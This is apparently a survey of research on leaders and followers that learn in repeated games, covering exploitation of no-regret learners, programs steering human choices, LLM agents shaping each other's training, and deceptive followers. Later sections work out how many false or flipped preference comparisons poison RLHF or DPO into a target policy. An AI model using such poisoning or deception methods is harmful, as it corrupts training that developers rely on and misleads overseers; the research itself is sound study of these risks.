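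A no-swap-regret worker would do worse in this example. It would stop working soon after the pay stopped, so the employer would have no reason to offer more than 10%, and the worker would earn nothing. Being exploitable benefits the worker here, a possibility that Braverman and colleagues had left open for buyers.

The employer also needs to know when the job will end. If the job ended just before the pay cut, the employer would average 8, compared with 9 under the best fixed contract. Guruganesh and colleagues show that the advantage an employer can guarantee shrinks towards zero as the range of possible end dates widens.

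### Advising a learner

An adviser changes what the follower knows, but not prices or pay. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion. *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (Collina, Roth and Shao, 2023) gives the example of a drug company that designs trials to win a regulator's approval. In the standard model, the regulator knows how the company chose its trials and how likely drugs are to be safe, and works out what each result implies. A learning follower knows neither, and judges each signal by what happened after it in the past.

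Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, treat Stackelberg games, contracts and persuasion as one problem. In each round the leader makes a choice and may send a signal, and the follower picks an action. The leader's choice is a lottery in a Stackelberg game, a payment scheme in a contract, and the belief that a signal justifies in persuasion. As before, V is the Stackelberg value. If the follower learns separately for each signal, with total regret R or total swap regret S over T rounds, the leader's average payoff is:

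| Follower | Leader's average payoff |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Can be at least V − c₁√(R/T), using one fixed strategy |
| No-swap-regret | At most V + c₂S/T, whatever the leader does |
| Mean-based | Can be well above V |

The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the game, and the bounds assume that no follower action is weakly dominated. If R and S are both √T, over a million rounds the leader may fall short of V by about 0.03c₁ but can exceed it by only 0.001c₂.

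The leader's possible loss is larger than its possible gain because rare mistakes by the follower can greatly reduce the leader's payoff. An average regret of 0.01 allows the follower to make mistakes in a tenth of all rounds that each lower its own payoff by 0.1. If each mistake lowers the leader's payoff by 1, the leader loses 0.1 per round on average, which is the square root of the follower's regret. The possible gain is smaller because a slight change to the leader's strategy, in proportion to the regret, would make the follower's choices exactly optimal, and the leader could then earn at most V.

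Lin and Chen also show how an adviser can exploit a mean-based follower. The state is A or B with equal probability, and only the adviser sees it. The payoffs are nearly those of the two-by-three game, with the states replacing Top and Bottom and the adviser's payoff listed first.

| State | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0.1 | 0, −1 | −2, 0 |
| B | 0, −1 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

(The paper's table gives the adviser −2 for Middle in state A, but its calculation uses 0.) The Stackelberg value is 0, as in that game.

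Suppose the adviser sends green in state A and red in state B for 2,000 rounds, then swaps the colours for another 2,000. In the first half, the follower learns to answer green with Left and red with Middle. After the swap, green means B, and Left's small lead soon runs out, as it did in the two-by-three game. The follower then answers green with Right about 900 times, earning the adviser 2 each time. It keeps answering red with Middle because Middle's total is so large, and the adviser earns nothing from those rounds. The adviser averages 0.45 per round.

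In both halves the colour reveals the state completely. A follower who knew about the swap would average 0.55, but the learner averages 0 because it relies on records from before the swap.

A leader who wants only V doesn't need such tricks. In ordinary persuasion, the adviser must commit to a signalling rule, because otherwise the follower has no reason to trust its signals. Lin and Chen's adviser makes no commitment, but it can use the same rule every round and let the follower learn what the signals mean.

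The limit for no-swap-regret followers doesn't extend to followers with private information, such as a buyer that alone knows its value for the item. This is why Braverman and colleagues' careful buyer compares its behaviour across values as well as bids.

### Misleading one's own agent

A firm that uses a learning program to set its prices or production can steer other firms' programs by misleading its own program about what the firm wants. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies users who each tell a no-regret program what they want and then let the programs play each other.

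In one example, two firms make the same good at a cost of 1/2 per unit, and the price is 1 minus their total output. Each firm tells its program what production costs.

| Reported costs | Outputs | Price | True profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 each |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 and 1/64 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 each |

If one firm understates its cost, its program produces more and the rival's program learns to produce less. If it reports a cost of 3/8, the two firms produce exactly what a Stackelberg leader and follower would. But the rival has the same incentive to understate its cost. When both firms report 2/5, neither can gain by changing its report alone, and both earn less than if they had been honest, while their customers benefit from the lower price.

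Misreporting also works in the small two-by-two game. Up always beats Down for the row player, and honest reports lead to Up/Left, which gives it a payoff of 2. Suppose the row player tells its program that its payoff from Down/Left is 11 instead of 1. On average, the programs then play Up half the time and Left a tenth of the time, and the row player's true payoff is 3.3. Larger lies bring that payoff closer to 3.5, the Stackelberg value. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that a player with a dominant action like Up can gain by misreporting whenever its Stackelberg payoff is higher than its honest one, provided it can misreport its payoffs freely enough.

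Misreporting by both sides can also cancel out. In two-by-two games like matching pennies, where the players' interests are opposed, each user can gain if only they misreport, but when both misreport in equilibrium, they get the same payoffs as if both had reported truthfully. A related study found that users of learning programs do best to report truthfully in first-price auctions but gain by misreporting in second-price auctions. Without the programs, the second-price auction is the one that rewards honest bids.

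### Incentive or manipulation?

None of these leaders falsifies a reward; the buyer gets free items and the worker is paid. The buyer and the worker err by acting as though later rounds will resemble earlier ones. Braverman and colleagues write that the seller "lures" the buyer, but they don't consider the buyer obviously foolish, since it can't know whether a high price is temporary.

Hartline defines manipulation by the leader's payoff. A learning rule is manipulable if, in some game, a leader can beat the Stackelberg value by an amount per round that doesn't vanish. This test is clear but doesn't measure harm. The free-fall contract that raises the worker's payoff from 0 to 5 counts as manipulation, while a fixed strategy that leaves the follower with very little does not. Guruganesh and colleagues put more weight on the outcome and describe their contracts as "apparent exploitation" that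 can benefit both sides.

Another way to separate the two is to ask whether the plan would still work if the follower knew all of it. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2024) studies an employer who announces in advance how pay will depend on everything that has happened so far, including threats to pay little later if the project leaves the agreed course. This plan depends on the agent knowing it, because the agent looks ahead and follows the plan only because doing so pays best. A free-fall contract would not work if the worker knew about the pay cut, because the worker would stop working when it came. The adviser's swap of colours would also fail if the follower knew about it. A firm's plan to mislead its own program would still work, at least if the rival can't change its own report, because the rival's best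 reply to the extra output is still to produce less.

A plan can pass the test and still harm others. Hartline describes a market in which one seller commits to a high price, the others respond by raising theirs, and all the sellers gain at the customers' expense. Collusion law focuses on explicit agreements, and these sellers have made none. Hartline calls the first seller's behaviour uncompetitive but leaves open whether it is collusion, partly because an observer can't distinguish this seller from one who sets a high price out of ignorance.

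## What has been shown on people and language models?

Nearly every follower so far has been a mathematical learner or a program in a simulation. Researchers have also tried to steer online workers playing for small sums, and a small language model trained for the purpose. The work on poisoning human preference data is mostly theory, with one test on real data. None of these studies tested a deployed system.

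### Steering people's choices

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a program, the adversary, to steer people's choices in a simple game. The game comes from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. A participant chooses between two squares on a screen 100 times. After each choice, a smiling face appears, worth one cent, or a sad face, worth nothing. Before each choice, the adversary decides whether each square will pay. It tries to get the participant to choose one square, the target, as often as possible, but it must place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the whole game.

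Because of this rule, someone who always chose the same square would earn 25 cents, whichever square it was. In Stackelberg terms, the follower's two actions are tied, and the adversary can break the tie only through the timing of the rewards.

Reinforcement learning needs far more practice than human volunteers can provide, so the researchers first trained a recurrent neural network, a network with memory, to predict people's next choices, using records of 484 people who had played without an adversary. They then trained the adversary against this network. In the experiment, the network took each participant's choices as input, and the adversary used the network's internal state to place the next rewards.

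The 157 participants, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% in simulations against the network. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the two groups of people may have differed. They also warn that a network trained on ordinary play may predict badly once an adversary pushes people into unfamiliar situations.

In simulations, the adversary began by rewarding the target repeatedly. Once the simulated player had settled on the target, the adversary used up the other square's rewards while the player wasn't choosing it, and rewarded the target only occasionally to save rewards for later. If the player switched to the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after one unrewarded try of the other square, so the adversary placed a reward on the other square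 just after they had left it.

How well these tactics worked depended on the learner. The researchers trained a second adversary against Q-learning, and it got Q-learners to choose the target 73.4% of the time. The same adversary got the network that imitated people to choose the target only 58.1% of the time, and the adversary trained for people reached only 55.2% against Q-learners. The plans against mean-based learners worked on a family of algorithms, but here the leader needed a good model of the particular follower.

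In another task, the adversary controlled only the order in which 350 shapes appeared. Participants had to press a key for the common kind, which made up 90% of the shapes, and hold back for the rare kind. The adversary had no access to participants' responses. It spread the rare shapes through the task but placed more of them towards the end, when people make more errors. The 139 participants who saw this order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. This is an increase of nearly a quarter, but only about two more errors in 350 trials.

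The last task was a ten-round trust game. In each round an investor received 20 units and sent any part of them to a trustee. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the trustee returned a share of its choice. People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee. One version of the adversary tried to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round, much like the employer with the free-fall contract. Against 209 people it earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random.

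A second version had the objective of making both sides' total earnings equal. If the investor sends 10 units, for example, the trustee receives 30 and can return 10, leaving each side with 20. But if the investor sends fewer than 5, the investor ends the round ahead even if the trustee returns nothing, so this version also repaid generously at first to encourage larger investments. With 155 people, it left a smaller gap between the two sides' earnings than either the random trustee or the selfish one. The selfish and equalizing versions differed only in the adversary's objective, so this is a rare experimental example of one method serving both hostile and benevolent leaders.

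### A simple rule does as well

Dan and Loewenstein's competition later tested many ways of steering people in the same game, with 3,521 participants. The winning entry, described in Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem's *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (2025), didn't use a neural network. It was based on the idea that people like to find and follow regular patterns. As long as a participant keeps choosing the target, rewards arrive at regular intervals that slowly lengthen from one round to four. If the participant tries the other square, the pattern stops and starts again only after they return to the target. The program hides the other square's rewards in rounds when the participant seems committed to the target, and leaves any remaining ones until the end.

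Two slightly different versions led participants to choose the target 70.4% and 69.2% of the time, or 69.8% overall. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary achieved almost exactly the same rate, though with different participants. The best schedule fixed in advance, which gave everyone the same rewards in the same order, came within about five percentage points of this. The leader therefore didn't need to watch the follower to produce most of the effect.

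Participants who were steered earned slightly less. Those who chose each square between 40% and 60% of the time earned 28 cents on average against the winning program, and the rest earned 24.6. The second group did almost as well as if they had chosen one square throughout, so on average they had hardly any regret in the sense used for no-regret learners. But they missed the few extra cents that came from continuing to check both squares.

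The competition's organisers conclude in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) that methods based on quantitative models of learning shaped behaviour best, whereas Shani-Narkiss and colleagues credit a psychological idea. The two conclusions may be about different parts of the competition, which had separate tracks for fixed schedules and for programs that respond to the participant.

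All these results come from short games with tiny stakes. A participant in the choice task had little reason to look for a manipulator and no way to consult anyone else.

### Language models that shape each other's training

In the experiments on people, the leader trained against a frozen copy of the follower. Research on opponent shaping instead trains an agent to influence how another agent learns while that agent is still learning. Foerster and colleagues introduced the best-known early method, LOLA, in 2018. A LOLA agent takes into account how its behaviour will change its opponent's next update. When two such agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they learned tit-for-tat, in which each player copies the other's last move. But LOLA works only if the opponent's learning rule is known, and it accounts for only one update ahead. In 2022, Lu and colleagues removed both limits by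 treating the opponent's whole course of learning as one long game, in which the agent learns by trial and error which behaviour brings the most reward over many updates.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted this second approach to language models. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a very small model by current standards, and each move was a single word or letter, such as "C" for cooperate. The ordinary player saw the rules and the result of the last round, and a standard reinforcement learning method updated its weights after every episode of 20 rounds. The other player, the shaper, also saw a running count of past outcomes. Its weights were updated only after five episodes, to increase its total payoff over all of them, so its training rewarded moves that increased its payoff by influencing the opponent's updates.

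The table gives average payoffs per round after training. The second column is the Stackelberg value of a single round, for comparison.

| Game | Stackelberg value | Two ordinary players | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | 0 | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 3 | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
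| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus | 1 | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In chicken and the stag hunt, the shaper did what any Stackelberg leader could do, and it earned almost exactly the Stackelberg value. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and a driver who is certain to go straight forces the other to swerve, so the partner lost. In the stag hunt, a player who is certain to hunt the stag gives the other player a reason to join in, so the partner gained.

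In the last game, the researchers gave the shaper a bonus for mutual cooperation, which raised its payoff for that outcome from 3 to 6. The partner still had a reason to defect in any single round. But a leader in a repeated game can commit to a rule such as tit-for-tat, which makes cooperation the partner's best choice too. So the shaper can earn well above the one-round value without misleading its partner.

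In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the shaper defected almost every time while its partner kept cooperating. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player who defects alone gets 4 while the other gets 0. The shaper earned 3.96, which Garcia Segura and colleagues point out is more than any tit-for-tat or known extortion strategy could earn. The partner earned 0.10, though it could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by always defecting. In matching pennies, the partner also became so predictable that the shaper guessed nearly every move.

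Neither result would have lasted long against a no-regret learner with two actions, so these learners were much easier to lead than the ones in the theory. One likely reason is that a player who cooperates in almost every round rarely discovers the payoff from defecting. The researchers measured the payoffs after training had stopped, so the results don't show how long the partner would have kept cooperating if it had continued to learn.

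To test whether extra information explained the shaper's success, the researchers gave one ordinary player a count of the outcomes in the current episode. The count made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In chicken it seemed to help at first, but when the opponent started from different habits, the better-informed player always did worse. The shaper succeeded against opponents that began by cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. But the researchers adjusted its training settings for different games and opponents because the usual settings gave unstable results, and an outside attacker might not get enough attempts to do the same.

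The players in the experiments also couldn't talk, negotiate or reason in writing before a move, which leaves out most of what language models do. The results apply to agents whose developers keep training them on their interactions with others. An agent with fixed weights can adapt within a conversation, but Garcia Segura and colleagues did not test that kind of learning.

### Adding false comparisons

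An attacker can also influence a language model through the human preferences its developers collect. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, ask how many false comparisons an attacker must add to make the trained model follow a target policy. They prove their results for simplified models, in which a reward is a weighted sum of a response's features. They assume the attacker knows everything about the training and can construct pairs of responses with whatever difference in features the attack requires.

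Suppose a developer has 1,000 honest comparisons of answers A and B, and people preferred A in 700 of them. In RLHF the reward model is fitted so that

probability that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. The attacker wants B to score 1 point more than A, which means that B must win about 73% of comparisons. It has to add about 1,600 in B's favour, so that B wins about 1,900 out of 2,600. With 10,000 honest comparisons in the same proportions, it would need about 16,000.

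The attacker can save a little by choosing its pairs well. Two answers that differ more have more influence on the reward model, but a comparison's influence fades as the model comes to agree with it. The best compromise is a pair whose scores end up about 1.28 apart, which reduces the 1,600 to about 1,550. If there is no honest data at all, the number needed is

n = λ‖ω†‖² / 0.278, rounded up.

ω† is the vector of weights in the reward model that produces the target policy, ‖ω†‖ is its length, and λ is the strength of a penalty that keeps the weights small. The constant 0.278 is the most that one comparison can contribute.

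*Regularisation* raises the number of comparisons the attacker needs. If β, the RLHF penalty for moving away from the reference policy, is zero, the trained model picks the answer with the highest score, so a narrow lead for B is enough. If β is positive, the attacker has to fake a reward large enough to overcome the penalty. Suppose the reference policy gives answer B 10% of the time and the attacker wants 90%. B's score then has to be 4.39β higher than A's. If λ is 1, and A and B differ by 1 in a single feature, the attacker needs one comparison when β is 0.1 and 70 when β is 1. A developer can't just increase β for safety, because that weakens the effect of honest comparisons in the same way.

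When honest data is present, most of Nika and colleagues' results are upper limits on how much false data the attacker needs, and these limits can be far too high. In the example with 1,000 honest comparisons, their general formula gives a limit of about 7,200 false ones. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* cites their work as showing that the number of false comparisons must grow in proportion to the amount of honest data. That is true in the example, but an upper limit can't prove it in general.

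The training method also matters. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the policy directly to favour the preferred answers, without a reward model. With no honest data, the number of false comparisons an attacker needs grows with the square of the distance between the target policy's parameters and those of the reference policy. Nika and colleagues conclude that the greater this distance, the better DPO resists the attack compared with RLHF.

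The proof supports this only when the honest dataset is small. With λ = 1 and 10,000 honest comparisons, it guarantees nothing unless the distance is more than about 53. A shift that large could multiply the odds of one answer over another by e^53, which is far more than an attacker would normally want. For datasets of realistic size, the result therefore gives little reason to prefer DPO.

Nika and colleagues ran no experiments, but they list earlier ones by others on language models, including Rando and Tramèr's work on planting a hidden function through poisoned feedback.

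### Flipping labels instead

An attacker who can edit existing records needs to change fewer than it would have to add. In the example with 1,000 comparisons, it can switch 431 of the 700 labels that favour A, about a quarter of the number it would have to add, and B then wins 73% of the comparisons. But the attacker can use only the pairs of answers already in the dataset.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* works out which labels to flip under DPO, for policies that depend on a weighted sum of features. During training, each comparison pulls the parameters towards its preferred answer. The strength of the pull is p, the probability that the current model gives to the opposite preference. After a flip, the comparison pulls the other way with strength 1 − p. The total change is p + (1 − p) = 1, whatever the current parameters are. Each flip therefore has a fixed effect,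 a vector that the attacker can calculate in advance:

v = β × (features of the preferred answer − features of the other answer).

The attacker then has to find a set of these vectors that adds up to the shift it needs. Deciding whether such a set exists is NP-hard in general, but some attacks are easy to rule out. If each vector has length 1, ten flips produce a shift of 10 when all the vectors point the same way, but at most about 4.4 when no two have a similarity above 0.1. A varied dataset can therefore be harder to poison with a few flips.

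The paper gives two search methods. One looks for the smallest set of labels to flip but becomes slow on large datasets. The other repeatedly picks the comparison whose vector best matches the shift still needed. The paper tests both on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, a public collection of people's choices between written answers. On a subset of 50 comparisons, both methods found the same seven labels to flip, one in about 0.7 seconds and the other in about 0.0001 seconds. Training on the altered data produced a policy a distance of 0.012 from the target and 0.224 from the policy trained on the original data.

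This test was easier than a real attack. The researchers picked seven labels at random and defined the target as the policy that flipping them would produce, so they knew a solution existed. A real attacker would start with a desired behaviour and might find that no small set of flips produces it. The trained policy was also simple and built on fixed features, not a whole language model. In a neural network, the effect of a flip generally changes during training, so the attacker can't calculate it in advance in the same way.

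## What if the follower deceives the leader?

So far the follower has responded naively, either by choosing the action with the highest immediate payoff or by following a fixed learning rule. But a leader who doesn't know the follower's payoffs has to learn them from the follower's responses. A follower who realises this can respond in ways that mislead the leader about those payoffs.

### Posing as someone else

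*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a defender who can patrol one of two conservation areas while a poacher attacks one of them. The poacher is type A or type B with equal probability, depending on black-market prices, and only the poacher knows which. Each cell lists the payoffs of the defender, a type A poacher and a type B poacher, in that order.

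| | Attack area 1 | Attack area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol area 1 | 1, −1, −1 | −1, 1/3, 1 |
| Patrol area 2 | −1, 3, 1 | 0.99, −1, −1 |

If the defender patrols area 1 with probability p, a type A poacher gets 3 − 4p from attacking there and 4p/3 − 1 from attacking area 2. These payoffs are equal at p = 3/4, which is the defender's best commitment against type A. The poacher then attacks area 1 and gets 0, and the defender gets 1/2. Against type B, the best commitment is p = 1/2, and both players get 0.

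Suppose a type A poacher behaves exactly as type B would. The defender settles on p = 1/2, and the poacher attacks area 1 and gets an average payoff of 1 instead of 0. The defender's payoff drops from 1/2 to 0. Gan and colleagues call this imitative deception. The defender can't detect it by watching the poacher, because a real type B would make the same choices.

The defender can remove the incentive to lie by patrolling area 1 slightly more than half the time when it seems to face type B. A real type B then attacks area 2, and the defender loses about 0.005. An impostor must also attack area 2 to pass as type B, and would get −1/3, which is less than it gets by being honest. (The paper prints −1, but the conclusion is the same.) The defender now averages about 0.25 over the two types, instead of 0. This assumes that the impostor always behaves like type B. A poacher who returned to area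 1 would gain for a while, but would also reveal the lie.

Finding the best policy of this kind is quick when the number of types is fixed. With many types, even approximating the best policy within a useful factor is NP-hard. The proof again relies on the difficulty of finding large independent sets.

### How far a lie can go

Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, let the follower claim any payoffs at all. They prove that it can bring about an outcome, consisting of a leader's strategy x and a response j, exactly when

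u₁(x, j) ≥ M, where M = max over y of [ min over k of u₁(y, k) ].

M is the leader's maximin payoff, the most it can guarantee itself however the follower responds. No lie can push the leader below M, because the leader could always play its safest strategy instead. To bring about an outcome in which the leader plays x and gets at least M, the follower acts as if it would respond to commitments that look better than x with whatever hurts the leader most. The leader's best choice is then x.

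The pretended responses also have to fit some payoff table, or the leader might notice that no real follower would respond that way. Birmpas and colleagues show that the follower can always compute a suitable table in polynomial time. The follower finds its best outcome by solving one linear program for each response, maximising its true payoff while leaving the leader at least M. The leader uses a similar method to find its best commitment.

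In the small game with rows Up and Down, the follower gets 1 at Up/Left and Down/Right and 0 elsewhere. The leader wants the follower to play Right, and plays Up as often as it can without making the follower switch to Left. The follower can therefore gain by pretending to like Right less than it does.

| Claimed payoff at Down/Right | Leader plays Up | Leader's payoff | Follower's true payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
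| 1 (the truth) | 50% | 3.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 3.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 3.09 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 3.01 | 0.99 |

M is 2 in this game, so the leader still gets more than its maximin payoff. The follower gains nothing by pushing the leader's payoff lower.

Deception hurts the leader more in security games. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, prove that an attacker can always do best by misleading the defender into playing a maximin strategy. Under a mild condition, the attacker can do this by pretending to gain exactly what the defender loses. The defender could have worked out its maximin strategy without observing the attacker, so it gains nothing from learning. Posing as type B works so well in the poaching example because type B's gains are almost exactly the defender's losses.

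A follower's lie can also help the leader. In one prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player −1, mutual defection gives each −2, and a lone defector gets 0 while the other player gets −3. An honest follower always defects, so the leader defects too and both get −2. But if the follower pretends that mutual cooperation is worth 0 to it, it appears willing to cooperate only with a leader who is certain to cooperate. The leader therefore commits to cooperating, and both get −1. In the version of Gan, Xu and colleagues, the follower claims a payoff of 1. A leader who can randomise would then cooperate only half the time, and the follower would get −2, the same as if it had been honest.

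### What the liar has to know

These lies require the follower to know the leader's payoffs. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) shows that even when the leader keeps its payoffs private, a follower can learn what it needs by claiming various payoffs and watching which commitment the leader makes in reply. In the small game, for example, if the follower claims that Right is always better than Left, the leader commits to Up, which shows that the leader prefers Up/Right to Down/Right. The number of tests the follower needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

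The leader has to treat each claim as coming from a new follower, which is plausible on a platform where anyone can open several accounts. The method also assumes that the follower can check whether an outcome is among the leader's best when several are equally good.

*Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (Yu and Chen, 2024) studies a leader who runs a no-regret algorithm on its own rewards and never asks about the follower's payoffs. In each round, the follower sees the leader's action before replying. The leader's payoff comes first.

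| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.05 |
| Action 2 | 0.2, 1 | 0.3, 0.1 |

An honest follower always gives reply 1, so the leader learns to play action 1 and the follower gets 0.1. If the follower answers action 1 with reply 2, it gives up 0.05 each time, but action 1 now appears to give the leader only 0.1. The leader then switches to action 2, which gives the leader 0.2 and the follower 1.

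In general, the follower can find its best lie by checking the outcomes in order, starting with its favourite. For each one, it plans to answer every other leader action with the reply that is worst for the leader, and it stops at the first outcome the leader would then prefer. In simulations with five actions per player and random payoffs, this method raised the follower's average reward by about 0.22. The gain was about 0.3 in a test where the follower had to learn both players' payoffs from noisy observations.

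Yu and Chen conclude that a follower who sees only its own rewards can do no better than respond honestly. This seems too strong, because the follower in the example has only four ways to respond to the leader's two actions. It could try each one until the leader stopped changing its strategy, then keep the one that gave it the highest reward.

### Why a slow leader gets honest answers

A lie usually lowers the follower's reward now and raises it later. In *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) use this delay to restore honest responses when the leader is patient and the follower discounts future rewards by a factor γ per round. The discount may reflect impatience or the chance that the follower will leave.

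Their leader waits D rounds before using anything it has observed. A lie told today therefore can't affect the leader's play until D rounds later. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, everything the follower could gain from then on is worth at most

ε = γᴰ / (1 − γ)

today, so the follower will never give up more than ε in a single round to mislead the leader. With γ = 0.9, ε is 3.5 after a delay of 10 rounds, which rules out nothing, but about 0.05 after 50 rounds.

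In the small game, the follower claims a payoff of 0.1 at Down/Right. If the leader tests this claim by playing Up 30% of the time, the follower has to answer Left to support it, which lowers its payoff by 0.4. A successful lie then gains it about 0.41 per round. If this one answer secured that gain permanently, then with γ = 0.9 and a leader who reacts in the next round, the gain would have a discounted value of 3.7, so the follower would lie. With a delay of 50 rounds, the value would fall to 0.02, and the follower would tell the truth.

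The follower may still lie when it loses little by doing so. For example, when the leader plays Up 49% of the time, answering Left instead of Right lowers the follower's payoff by only 0.02. The leader therefore also needs a learning method that tolerates wrong answers where the follower is nearly indifferent. Haghtalab and colleagues design such methods for security games, pricing and several other problems.

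Waiting increases the leader's losses, because the leader keeps playing a poor strategy in the meantime. The simplest approach runs D copies of a learning algorithm in turn, which can multiply the leader's losses from learning by D. Collecting the answers in batches often leads to smaller losses. In security games and pricing, the delay then adds to the leader's losses instead of multiplying them, provided that the leader knows γ.

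The necessary delay also grows with the follower's patience. Their formula requires 70 rounds to bring ε down to 0.01 when γ is 0.9, and 922 rounds when γ is 0.99. No delay is long enough if the follower cares as much about the distant future as about the present.

### When the follower can lie only so much

Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, consider a follower who doesn't discount at all, but whose total lying is limited. The follower has a private type, a single number ζ, and the leader sets an incentive each round using its current estimate z of that number. Apart from a constant, the follower's cost in each round is

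a·m² + q·(z − z*)²,

where m is how far it departs from its honest response, z* is the estimate it would like the leader to hold, and a and q are positive constants. Since z* never equals ζ unless ζ is zero, the follower nearly always has a reason to mislead the leader. The budget C limits the expected total of a·m² over T rounds.

In the worst case, the leader's total loss compared with knowing ζ is of order

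max{ log T, min{C, T} }.

The log T term comes from noise. The leader sees the follower's actions imperfectly, so even if the follower is honest, the leader's squared error after t rounds is about 1/t, and these errors add up to about log T over T rounds.

A lying follower causes loss by imitating another type. Suppose two types are so close that one can pass for the other by shifting every action by the same small amount. With a budget of 10,000 over a million rounds, the follower can shift each action by about 0.1, ignoring constants. The leader then sees exactly the actions the other type would have taken, so a rule that identifies one type accurately must misjudge the other by about 0.1. The squared errors of 0.01 per round add up to 10,000, the size of the budget.

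This bound applies to every rule that estimates the type from past observations, so the leader can't avoid the loss by updating slowly. A simple rule achieves the same order of loss. The leader averages the follower's past actions after correcting for the effect of the incentive, and doesn't need to know C. If C grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round still goes to zero.

Güçlü and colleagues also describe a case in which a small lie by the follower helps the leader. The leader uses only the latest observation, so its estimate is about 46% of the true value, and the follower wants a higher estimate. A small lie moves the estimate closer to the truth, but this reduces the leader's loss by only about 0.3%, and larger lies increase the loss.

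### Who ends up leading

Announcing a strategy first doesn't guarantee a player the leader's advantage. In Haghtalab and colleagues' setting, the leader keeps that advantage because it can wait longer than the follower. Chen and colleagues point out that their setting is the reverse, because the follower can take many rounds to learn how to lie, while the leader immediately optimises against each claim.

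When both players plan equally far ahead, the outcome can depend on what each knows about the game. Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024), in *Is Knowledge Power?*, study two such players choosing learning algorithms for a repeated game that one knows fully and the other only partly. They look for equilibria, which are pairs of algorithms from which neither player would want to switch. The informed player can always get its Stackelberg value in some equilibrium, but in some cases the less informed player can't get its own in any. This can happen even if the less informed player can work out which game it is in, because if it used that knowledge to claim its Stackelberg value, the informed player would switch to an algorithm that kept it from learning. When neither player knows the game fully, the one who starts with less information can come out ahead if it can learn faster.

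Who leads also depends on how fast each side reacts, and the faster side ends up following. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies an institution that updates a decision rule while the people it judges adapt to that rule. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers write their emails to get past it, and the filter leads. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers lead, because they have to choose emails that will still work after the filter has reacted.

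Zrnic and colleagues also cite ride-sharing drivers who log off together, wait for the pricing algorithm to respond to the shortage, and log back on at the higher fare. The platform wrote the pricing rule, but the drivers can steer the algorithm because it reacts at once. An institution may still choose to react quickly, because following isn't always worse. In one standard model, where people alter their features to get a better prediction, both the institution and the people do better when the people lead.

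## Which learning rules leave a leader nothing to gain from changing course?

A follower can protect itself without lying by choosing a non-manipulable learning rule. Against such a rule, the leader cannot earn more than the Stackelberg value V per round in the long run by changing its strategy over time. In ordinary matrix games, every rule with low swap regret is non-manipulable.

The follower's average swap regret is

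S(T) = (1/T) × max over f of Σₜ [ u₂(aₜ, f(bₜ)) − u₂(aₜ, bₜ) ]

where f names a substitute f(b) for each action b, which may be b itself. Ordinary regret allows only an f that gives the same substitute for every action, so swap regret is never smaller. A no-swap-regret learner is one whose expected average swap regret goes to zero, whatever the leader does.

Hartline illustrates the difference with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a tie scores −6 for both players. Suppose the leader alternates between Paper and Scissors for 1,000 rounds, and the learner plays Scissors whenever the leader plays Paper and Paper whenever the leader plays Scissors.

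| Learner's play | 500 rounds against Paper | 500 rounds against Scissors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors and Paper, as played | 500 | −500 | 0 |
| Always Rock | −500 | 500 | 0 |
| Always Paper | −3,000 | −500 | −3,500 |
| Always Scissors | 500 | −3,000 | −2,500 |
| As played, with Rock in place of Paper | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

No single action would have earned more than 0, so the learner's ordinary regret is zero. Replacing Paper with Rock would have earned it 1,000 more, so its swap regret is 1 per round.

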